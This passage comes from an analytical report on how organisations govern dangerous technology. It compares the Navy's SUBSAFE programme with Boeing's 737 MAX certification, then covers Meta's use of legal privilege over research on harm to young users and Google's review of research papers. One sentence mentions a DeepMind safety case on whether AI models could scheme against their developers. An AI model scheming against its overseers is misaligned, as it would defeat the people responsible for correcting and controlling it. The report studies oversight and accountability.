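| Who can grant exceptions | The FAA, which accepted that a modern crew-alerting system would be impractical and expensive on the MAX | The technical authority, on a formal request |
| Whom the checkers answer to | Boeing managers, for pay and promotion | For new submarines, a chain of command separate from the programme manager's |
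| What happens if evidence is missing | The FAA may never learn that it exists | The submarine cannot be certified |

The separation is only partial. The head of submarine procurement, who is the programme manager's superior, certifies new submarines. For a submarine already in service, the programme manager and the safety office belong to the same directorate. The final approval therefore rests with someone who wants the submarine delivered, but that official cannot give it over the objection of the technical authority or the safety office, whereas the officials who launched Challenger did not even have to hear an objection.

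Reviewers also do not have to prove that a submarine is dangerous. The Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning verifiable facts, such as a weld record or a pressure test, with the signature of the person who did the work. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify a submarine without such evidence, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Under this rule, the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch would not have needed to show that the seals would fail, because nobody could produce evidence that the seals worked at such low temperatures.

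Auditors examine each submarine before its sea trials. They also periodically visit every organisation that does SUBSAFE work, including the Navy's own headquarters, to check its procedures. NASA (2002), which studied the programme shortly before the loss of Columbia, reported that it was relatively immune to budget pressure and summed up the reason as "no certification, no submarine". Each year staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and are reminded that people were dying as it was made. Many designers and senior managers go to sea on the trials, so they share the risk they have approved.

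### How much the loss record proves

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, or one every three years. In the following forty years it lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE, and Sullivan said the evidence suggested the programme would not have prevented the loss. But the Navy was still sending uncertified submarines to sea five years after Thresher sank.

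The comparison makes SUBSAFE look more effective than it was, because it includes the primitive submarines of the 1910s and 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost only three submarines: Cochino after battery explosions in 1949, Stickleback after a collision in 1958, and Thresher. At that rate, it would have had about a 1% chance of losing at most one in the next forty years, so something had improved. But SUBSAFE is not mainly meant to prevent battery explosions and collisions. If Thresher is the only relevant loss, the earlier rate was one in eighteen years, and the Navy would have had about an 11% chance of going forty years without another by luck alone.

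The Navy's response to its own lapses is better evidence. In the mid-1980s, audits and a series of equipment failures revealed what Sullivan called "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements, a pattern similar to the one Diane Vaughan described at NASA. The loss of Challenger in 1986 made the Navy's review more urgent. The Navy strengthened its audits and its safety office before the complacency could cause the loss of a submarine.

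### Can an organisation be reliably safe?

Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether any organisation can run a dangerous technology for decades without a disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the pessimistic answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that two properties together make serious accidents inevitable in the long run. The first is interactive complexity, where small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene.

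Perrow argues that good management cannot fully solve this, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires strict central rules that everyone follows at once. Extra safety devices can also make matters worse, since they add parts that may interact.

Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the flight decks of US aircraft carriers, where accidents were much rarer than the danger of the work would suggest. Their work became known as high-reliability theory, which attributes this safety to leaders who value safety as much as output, people who check one another's work, constant training, and authority that moves to whoever understands the problem. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor can halt a landing.

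Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a long list of near-disasters, even though the armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, conditions that should have favoured high-reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

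The alarm was itself a safety device, as Perrow might have predicted. Sagan also found that commanders often hid or explained away such episodes to avoid blame, so the organisation did not learn from them and its clean record looked more reassuring than it was. La Porte replied in 1994 that the Berkeley group had described how some organisations achieve unusual safety, and had never claimed that any was free of accidents. Both sides accept that accidents will happen, but disagree about how far good organisation can reduce them and for how long.

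In the 737 MAX crashes, one bad sensor set off software, confusing warnings and a fatal struggle within minutes. This sequence resembles a normal accident, but it was foreseeable. Boeing's engineers had asked about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of the software two years or more before the first crash. Their questions got too little attention, which is the kind of organisational failure that high-reliability researchers think people can prevent.

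SUBSAFE provides some evidence for each side. Its standards slipped in the 1980s after two decades of success, much as Sagan would expect. Sullivan later described the same cycle in a lecture reported by NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme: "So you get complacent and guess what happens? You get another tragedy." Yet auditors caught the decline in time. The programme seems to show that an organisation can control a danger for decades if engineers understand its physical causes well. It provides much less evidence about new technology, where nobody can yet list the ways it will fail.

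### What a company could copy

The Navy has offered the model to industry, for example in slides on its safety culture at a workshop on offshore oil and gas. But in a hearing transcript published by the Department of Energy, an official of the Navy's nuclear reactor programme warned that the programme's lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience.

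A for-profit company can work under a system like SUBSAFE. Electric Boat builds submarines under it, and had to keep meeting its rules in the 1990s, when orders fell from five submarines a year to about one every two years. But Electric Boat has no customer who would accept an uncertified submarine. The Navy pays for any delay, and its own sailors suffer if the work is bad. Boeing's customers wanted the MAX soon, wanted to avoid retraining their pilots, and could buy from Airbus instead.

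An ordinary company could still copy the rule that people outside the product team must agree to a release. It would work best for a short list of severe dangers, because a veto over every flaw would be so expensive that executives would soon take it away. The people with the veto would also need protection where the panel found Boeing's reviewers vulnerable. A board committee could set their pay and approve any decision to move or dismiss them.

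A separate technical authority would be just as useful. If the office that writes a safety standard is also the only one that can relax it, a product manager with a deadline has to request an exception in writing, and auditors can later count the exceptions. Such an office would have had to settle what safeguards a Critical model needed before OpenAI had one to sell. Few AI companies commit even to internal audit, so they would have to build most of this from scratch.

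The rule that missing evidence is a reason to stop is harder to apply to AI. Engineers can rely on a weld record because they know what a good weld looks like. AI developers can record every test they run, but they don't know which results would prove a model safe, so the rule might block every release if applied strictly and none if applied loosely. They could still use it for simpler questions, such as whether staff completed the planned tests on the final version of the model.

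The easiest safeguard to copy is one Boeing failed to use. A company can refuse to sign any contract or offer any bonus that pays out only if its reviewers reach a particular conclusion. Boeing's agreement with Southwest made money depend on the answer to a safety question more than five years before the FAA certified the aircraft.

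## Meta: research on harm to users under legal supervision

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and makes virtual reality headsets, employs researchers to study how its products affect people. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that, for each of eleven other problems, more of the teenage girls who struggled with it said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

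The Washington Post reported in 2025 that, about six weeks after the leak, Meta had changed its rules for sensitive research. Under the new rules, researchers studying subjects such as children or harassment could involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would keep their messages from "adverse parties". They could also write more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal".

Meta may have been wary of its own findings even before the leak. In court filings that Reuters covered in November 2025, school districts suing the company described a 2020 project in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and says the method was flawed. That is possible, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But one employee warned at the time that keeping quiet about the results would look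 like the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

### What the virtual reality researchers told the Senate

On 9 September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee about children who used the company's headsets. They were among six current and former employees who had sent documents to Congress. The six alleged that after the scrutiny Meta faced in 2021, its lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research to "establish plausible deniability", according to PhilSTAR Life's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025).

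In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn accused Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers. In his best-known example, a teenage boy interviewed in Germany told him that strangers had sexually propositioned the boy and a younger sibling in virtual reality. Before the hearing, PBS News recounted that Sattizahn said his supervisor had ordered the recording deleted, and that the final report left out the specific allegations.

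In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage wrote that she had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality and had concluded that Meta was not interested in prioritising users' safety. Senators also heard that nobody could tell them how many children had been harmed, because "Meta would not allow me to conduct this research" (quoted in The Federalist, *Meta Muzzled Child Safety Findings On Virtual Reality Platforms, Researchers Tell Congress*, 2025).

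Meta's spokesperson called the claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents, Fox News reported. The company said it had never banned all research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division on issues including youth safety. It had also told The Washington Post that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn called Meta's replies to the newspaper "dishonest, at best".

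The researchers were complaining about the questions they could not ask and the findings they could not write down, so the number of approved studies does not settle the dispute. A company could approve 180 studies and still refuse the one that would count the children approached by strangers. The privacy rule might explain why Meta deleted a recording, but a report could have described the boy's account without identifying his family. On the other hand, six people chose the documents that Congress saw, and even an accurate selection would not show how often lawyers intervened across the company.

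### Legal privilege and its exception

The 2021 advice to involve lawyers only makes sense because of legal privilege. In the United States, a client can refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court confirmed that a company can claim this protection for its lawyers' conversations with ordinary employees as well as executives. Upjohn's lawyers had questioned staff about suspected bribes to foreign officials. The court reasoned that a company's lawyers cannot give good advice if employees are afraid to tell them the facts.

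Legal privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the facts they contain. If a survey finds that a fifth of teenagers saw posts about self-harm, Meta cannot make that number secret by emailing it to a lawyer. But a lawyer's email advising against such a survey may stay secret permanently.

Courts make an exception to attorney-client privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. The opposing side can invoke the exception without first proving the crime. In the District of Columbia, it must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted the lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and then misused the advice. Courts there have also applied the exception to other serious misconduct that undermines the legal system, such as destroying evidence.

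### The ruling in the District of Columbia

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 for misleading consumers about the effects of its platforms on young people. While exchanging evidence, Meta handed over four documents in which researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers, then demanded them back as privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private and ruled on 23 October 2025. According to her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued by the D.C. Superior Court, lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work, and had done so specifically to reduce Meta's potential liability.

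Williams rejected two of the District's three arguments. One was that Meta had given up its privilege in October 2021, when its president of global affairs publicly denied that the company buried research it disliked. Williams held that the statement did not disclose any legal advice and that Meta had not made it to gain an advantage in court. A company can therefore publicly deny that it suppresses research and still keep its lawyers' advice about that research confidential.

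The District won on the crime-fraud exception. The messages dated from November 2022 to July 2023, and a related federal case over teenagers' mental health had been under way since at least October 2022. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its liability in that case. In a footnote, she stressed that she had not decided whether Meta had done so. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

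In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider and accused Meta of trying to recharacterise the messages by "sleight of hand", as Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*. Meta then asked the District's Court of Appeals to step in before the case was over, which appeal courts do only in exceptional circumstances. The court refused on 16 July, leaving the order in place. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court said Meta could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding that it had used legal advice to further a fraud. The appeal judges therefore did not have to decide whether they would have ruled the same way as Williams.

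### The same four documents in California

Two judges in California examined the same documents and upheld Meta's privilege. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the reasoning of one of them, federal magistrate judge Peter Kang, who asked what had happened to the research after the lawyers gave their advice.

| Document | The lawyers' involvement, according to Williams | What happened to the research, according to Kang |
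|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Advised removing parts that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them | Staff discussed changing a study proposal but in the end kept the wording |
| 3 | Tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health | Staff discussed a redesign with lawyers, and earlier versions survive |
| 4 | Advised on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | The slides changed, and earlier versions survive |

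Kang reasoned that Meta had not destroyed evidence, because anyone could compare the versions from before and after the advice. He ordered the company to hand over the earlier versions, and left the states free to try again if those turned out not to exist. The other judge, in Los Angeles, held that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, provided nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce* (2026), filed in support of Meta's appeal, quotes that ruling.

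Kang's approach works well when lawyers edit research. The states get the original slides and can show a jury what changed, even though they cannot read the lawyer's reasons. The approach doesn't help when lawyers stop a study before it begins, because there is no earlier version to compare. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence of harm, but they don't generally require it to create such evidence. A company that fears written warnings, like the one in the numerical example at the start, therefore gets the most protection from legal advice given before the research begins.

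Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a more senior federal judge in the same litigation, took a view that could apply to some of those blocked studies. At a hearing on 21 August 2026, Meta tried to stop Sattizahn from testifying about its lawyers' interference. She refused to exclude all of the evidence, and said that an attorney's comments on ongoing research are "business advice" and "not protected", according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). By that reasoning, Meta could not make its research confidential just by assigning a lawyer to supervise it. But she planned to rule on each message separately, held that one exhibit was entirely privileged, and doubted whether research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram. Meta settled with the states five days after the hearing.

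### The verdicts and the settlement

By then Meta had already lost two jury trials. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had knowingly damaged young users' mental health and had hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting children on its platforms. The penalty was $375 million (Newsday, 2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (ABA Journal, 2026). Meta has appealed against the Los Angeles verdict (Bangor Daily News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people (ABC 10 News, *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health*, 2026).

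The settlement of 26 August covers 47 states and the District of Columbia, and needs court approval. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) put the total at between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on whether companies such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube agree to similar terms. Meta would pay over ten years, so even the higher figure is about $1.7 billion a year, roughly 1% of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

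In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion, after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The case shows how much a company can have to pay when its conduct doesn't match its public statements, although it did not depend on the research about teenagers.

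These outcomes suggest that controlling the written record did not protect Meta very well. Concealment became part of the case against it, and the District's attorney general said Meta's "own internal research" had confirmed the harm, in a statement quoted by News From The States. But nobody can say what Meta would have paid if its lawyers had left the researchers alone. Franker findings might have led Meta to fix its products earlier, or given the states more evidence against it.

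The settlement would move some of the scrutiny outside Meta. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes an independent auditor with broad access to information and the right to take concerns to the states' attorneys general. The settlement would also bar Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta says an independent research foundation will receive data from users who consent. Outside researchers could then publish findings that Meta's lawyers might have discouraged. However, teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who do not, and none of the terms California announced limits how lawyers supervise Meta's own research.

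### The chatbot rules and the automated risk reviews

Meta's lawyers also review rules for its AI products, but their review has not always made those rules cautious. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

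Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Several departments had approved the document. Perhaps nobody senior had read all 200 pages closely, in which case the approvals meant little. If senior staff had read them closely, they were checking for something other than harm to children. A lawyer checking for liability may well approve a sentence that a child psychologist would have struck out.

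Other reviews at Meta now involve fewer people. In May 2025 NPR reported that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and social risk assessments. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complex issues. According to the documents, however, it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. That October, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because it had automated more of the work.

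Automation could make reviews more consistent, and a machine has no career to protect. But the system relies on the product team to describe its own project, and that team wants to launch. The FAA had the same problem when Boeing described MCAS as an addition to an older system. A human reviewer who is suspicious of an answer can ask the team about it, but an automated reviewer could ask follow-up questions only if its designers wanted it to.

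OpenAI has also faced a dispute over privilege. Authors suing the company over copyright asked why it had deleted datasets made from pirated books. OpenAI first answered that it had stopped using them, then argued that its reasons were privileged, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). A company could make the same argument about why it dropped a safety test.

### How privilege changes investigations of cyberattacks

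Security investigators often work for a company's lawyers. CrowdStrike, for example, worked for OpenAI's lawyers after the Hugging Face break-in. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, provides the best evidence on how this affects an investigation. It draws on interviews with more than sixty people involved in responding to cyberattacks, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators.

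A company that discovers a break-in to its network often calls a law firm first, and the law firm hires the investigators. That gives the company a better chance of keeping the investigators' findings out of a later lawsuit. Schwarcz and his colleagues found that lawyers, to improve that chance further, often told investigators not to recommend better defences, since a recommendation implies the old ones were inadequate. Some lawyers restricted direct contact between the investigators and the company's own security staff, or limited who could see the conclusions. Many told investigators not to write a report at all. The people repairing the network could therefore know less about the attack than the lawyers did.

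Court decisions had encouraged this caution. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a breach that had exposed the data of about 100 million people. The bank already had a contract with the investigator before the attack, would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway, and had shared it with about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. After that decision, a lawyer might well advise clients to put less in writing and share it with fewer people.

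Interviews cannot measure how often this happens, and the study does not show that companies with written reports suffer fewer attacks later. But it does suggest a drawback to Judge Williams's ruling, because when judges narrow a privilege, companies can respond by not creating documents they would have to disclose. The ruling that exposed four old conversations may also have led people to hold later ones in unrecorded phone calls.

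Schwarcz and his colleagues proposed protecting the findings of these investigations whether or not a lawyer took part, and requiring companies to disclose specified facts about the cyberattack. Investigators could then write candidly for the people fixing the system, and victims would still have evidence to use in court. The proposal depends on lawmakers listing the right facts in advance, which is easier for cyberattacks than for harms that researchers are only beginning to understand.

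### The case for letting lawyers read drafts

The Chamber of Commerce argued in its brief that Williams had treated ordinary legal work as misconduct. Lawyers routinely warn employees that opponents may read their documents, and point out where a draft presents one person's guess as the company's conclusion. An employee who writes "this is negligence" in a note may be using the word loosely, but opponents can use the note in court as evidence of wrongdoing. The brief argued that if judges could call any advice that reduces liability "obfuscation", companies would stop asking lawyers how to obey the law. It quoted *Upjohn*'s warning that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all".

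Lawyers who warn that a careful risk analysis can hurt a company in front of a jury have some experimental support. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service descriptions of companies whose products had caused deaths. Participants tended to impose higher punitive damages if the company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save than if it had done no such analysis. Real jurors hear both sides and deliberate together, so the effect in court may be smaller.

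If Meta's account of the data is right, the 2019 slide about body image should have said "one in three teen girls who already had body image issues" instead of "one in three teen girls". Any careful colleague could have suggested this correction, which would have made the finding more accurate and also protected the company's reputation.

The advice that Williams described is much harder to defend in this way. A lawyer who wants to remove a passage because investigators could use it is worried about who will read it, regardless of whether it is true. The Chamber's examples mostly concern wording, whereas some of the advice to Meta's researchers concerned which parts of a study should exist. Confidential advice could still be useful in those cases, for example if a lawyer warns that a finding creates a duty to act. But privilege protects that warning and advice to remove the finding equally,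 so outsiders can't tell which the company received.

### Confidential reports in aviation and hospitals

The aviation industry has found a different way to make people less afraid of what they write. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

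The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Analysts may phone for details. They then remove the name and anything else that would identify the person, and publish the lessons. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

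The FAA may not use the reports to punish people. When it discovers a violation by other means, it waives the penalty if the person reported it within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often a mistake happens.

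Congress gave hospitals a related protection in 2005. They can send confidential analyses of medical errors to approved patient safety organisations, and patients who sue generally cannot obtain those analyses. The patient's medical record is still available as evidence, so a hospital cannot hide what happened by reporting it to one of these organisations.

These schemes protect people who report candidly, in exchange for information that others can use. Every other airline can learn from a pilot's report, whereas a privileged message at Meta may never reach even the executives who could act on it. Such schemes suit some of the problems at Meta better than others. A researcher who learned that strangers were propositioning children could have reported it to a neutral body without naming the family, and other headset makers might have checked their own products. But the aviation system works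 partly because pilots mostly report their own unintentional mistakes. The complaint against Meta is that managers and lawyers made deliberate choices, which the FAA's waiver would not cover.

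## Google: review of research papers before publication

Google's researchers need approval before they submit work to outside journals and conferences. Reviewers can catch errors and protect trade secrets, but managers can also use the process to stop research that makes the company look bad. The best-known dispute over research inside Google concerned a conference paper. No lawsuit or product launch depended on it, whereas Meta's lawyers worried about findings that opponents could use in court.

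### The paper on large language models

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied how AI systems could harm people. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that the team helped persuade Google to offer face recognition only to media companies, and only for identifying public figures. Microsoft and Amazon were selling much broader services.

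In September 2020 Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, started "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The paper included no new experiments and drew on published studies of the energy that training consumes and the difficulty of finding bias in collections of text too large for anyone to check. It mentioned BERT, a Google model that helped run the company's search engine, more than a dozen times, but also discussed OpenAI's GPT-3.

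Gebru told Google's communications department and Jeff Dean, the head of research, about the project. Dean replied that he would learn from reading the paper. It passed internal review and went to the conference. In late November, Megan Kacholia, an executive, gave Gebru about a week to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru's manager received a list of the paper's faults, with instructions to read it to her but not to send it. By Gebru's account, the list contained no specific edits and described the paper as too bleak. Google later explained that managers had feared she would spread their feedback around the company.

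Dean gave Google's reasons in an email to staff, which appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before the conference deadline, and that the authors had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He also objected on scientific grounds that the paper discussed the environmental cost of large models but ignored later work on making them more efficient, and that it discussed bias but ignored recent research on reducing it.

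A reviewer could reasonably raise both points, since a survey that omits recent progress makes a problem look worse than it is. But the authors could have addressed them by adding citations and a few paragraphs. Gebru sent a six-page reply asking how to revise the paper, and Kacholia repeated the demand to withdraw it. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper, which suggests it met the field's usual standards, though Google was entitled to set higher ones.

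On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made the process more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after making sure her team could cope. The same day, she told an internal mailing list for women that Google was "silencing marginalized voices". The next day Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the message to the list as behaviour unfit for a manager.

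Dean told staff that Gebru had resigned. Gebru wrote on Twitter that she "hadn't resigned", according to Information Age, an Australian technology site. Both accounts are incomplete. Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, but she had expected to agree on a date, and Google chose one without her.

Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a protest letter, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for taking confidential documents. Mitchell had been searching her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. Dean apologised for not handling Gebru's departure with more sensitivity, and in May he admitted that Google had suffered a "reputational hit". One academic who saw the submitted draft of the paper thought it "middle of the road". If managers wanted to protect the company's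 image, they made a poor choice, because the paper would probably have attracted much less attention if Google had let it appear.

### Requests about tone

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) described a "sensitive topics" review that Google had introduced earlier that year. Researchers were to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as face analysis, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also covered the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

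One of the requests concerned a paper on recommender systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A draft seen by Reuters listed concerns that these systems could promote disinformation, produce discriminatory results and lead to political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges, so the request may have been partly about balance. But asking for a positive tone sets how a paper should sound regardless of the evidence, whereas a manager who wants balance can point to evidence the authors left out.

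Google was fairly open with its staff about the purpose of the reviews. On an internal page quoted by the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin, it warned that "seemingly inoffensive projects" can raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

Google's lawyers also edited papers, as Meta's later did. After Gebru left, the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in an internal email about changes the lawyers had made to another paper on language models. According to Simonite, he wrote that the lawyers had played down the problems it reported and removed references to Google's own technology.

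In February 2021 Google's research managers promised staff a clearer review process. They were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and said most papers would need no extra vetting, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). This would have spared most researchers a delay but done little to help those writing critical papers, because Google also planned to involve lawyers and product teams more closely in work on sensitive or commercial subjects.

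### Stricter vetting at DeepMind

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had a stronger commercial reason to keep its research to itself. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that in February 2023 Dean told researchers to hold off sharing their work, because OpenAI had been keeping up with Google by reading its papers.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, had made publishing harder still by introducing a tougher review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse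 than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. That reply doesn't answer the complaint about unflattering comparisons, because a lab can publish a lot and still leave those out. Some safety research does pass the vetting, including DeepMind's safety case about whether its models could scheme against their developers.

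DeepMind may also have lost staff because of the rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks researchers' careers. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki's founder noted that the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former employees also blamed rivals' pay, falling morale and the lab's turn towards products, so the figures cannot show how much the rules contributed. Of those who left in the latest year, 39% went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which guard their own methods closely, so freedom to publish is unlikely to have been the main attraction for them.

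Two of the leaders under whom Google tightened its rules stepped back in August 2026. Dean left to start a company, and Demis Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google's chief executive said Hassabis would keep advising on models and research.

### Secrecy, quality or embarrassment

A company may hold back a paper because it would reveal a commercial secret, because the science is poor, or because the findings are embarrassing. Managers have little reason to admit that findings are embarrassing when they can cite secrecy or poor science. The changes they ask for are often better evidence of their motive than the reason they give.

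| | Commercial secrecy | Scientific quality | Embarrassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers want the authors to change | Methods, code or data that a rival could copy | Errors, missing evidence and unsupported claims | Tone, unfavourable results and mentions of the company |
| When the paper can appear | Once the method is public or out of date | Once the authors have fixed the faults | Once the authors have softened it or the result is old news |
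| How reviewers treat a flattering paper | They hold it too if it reveals a method | They apply the same standard | They approve it easily |

"Stochastic Parrots" relied on published research, so commercial secrecy cannot explain why Google demanded its withdrawal. Dean objected to the paper's quality, but a revision would have met his objections. Fear of embarrassment is therefore a likelier motive, though the evidence does not prove it. Some people at Google thought other teams working on responsible AI resented the authors for intruding on their territory. Managers who had clashed with Gebru over the company's treatment of women and minorities may also have been less patient with her than with another author.

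The DeepMind reports are harder to classify. A paper showing that Google's model does worse than a rival's would embarrass Google and could lose it customers, though it contains no method for others to copy. The findings about OpenAI's weaknesses would not have embarrassed Google, but managers may have wanted to avoid a quarrel, or to avoid helping a competitor fix its faults.

A six-month embargo also doesn't show whether Google is protecting a secret method or its reputation. In that time a new method can lose some of its value, and Google can replace the model that did badly. A better test is whether Google will publish an unfavourable result promptly if the paper leaves out the secret method.

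Outsiders can sometimes detect selective publication by looking across many papers. Suppose Google's researchers run 100 studies comparing its models with a rival's, and each side wins half. If managers approve every win but only half the losses, readers see 75 papers, and Google wins in two-thirds of them. The papers would be misleading as a group even if each one were accurate. If independent researchers running similar tests found that Google won only half the time, the gap would be a warning sign. It would not prove that managers had blocked anything, because researchers may choose not to write up disappointing results.

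In April 2021 some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called for industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how. Readers could then see whether the public relations team had taken part. These disclosures would not cover papers that were never published, so a company would also have to publish how many papers it had delayed or refused, with the reasons its reviewers recorded at the time. An outside auditor could read a sample of the refused papers in confidence and check whether the reasons were true.

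### What ethics staff tell interviewers

Gebru's case was unusually public. Interview studies give a better idea of ordinary working life for people who raise ethical concerns inside technology companies.

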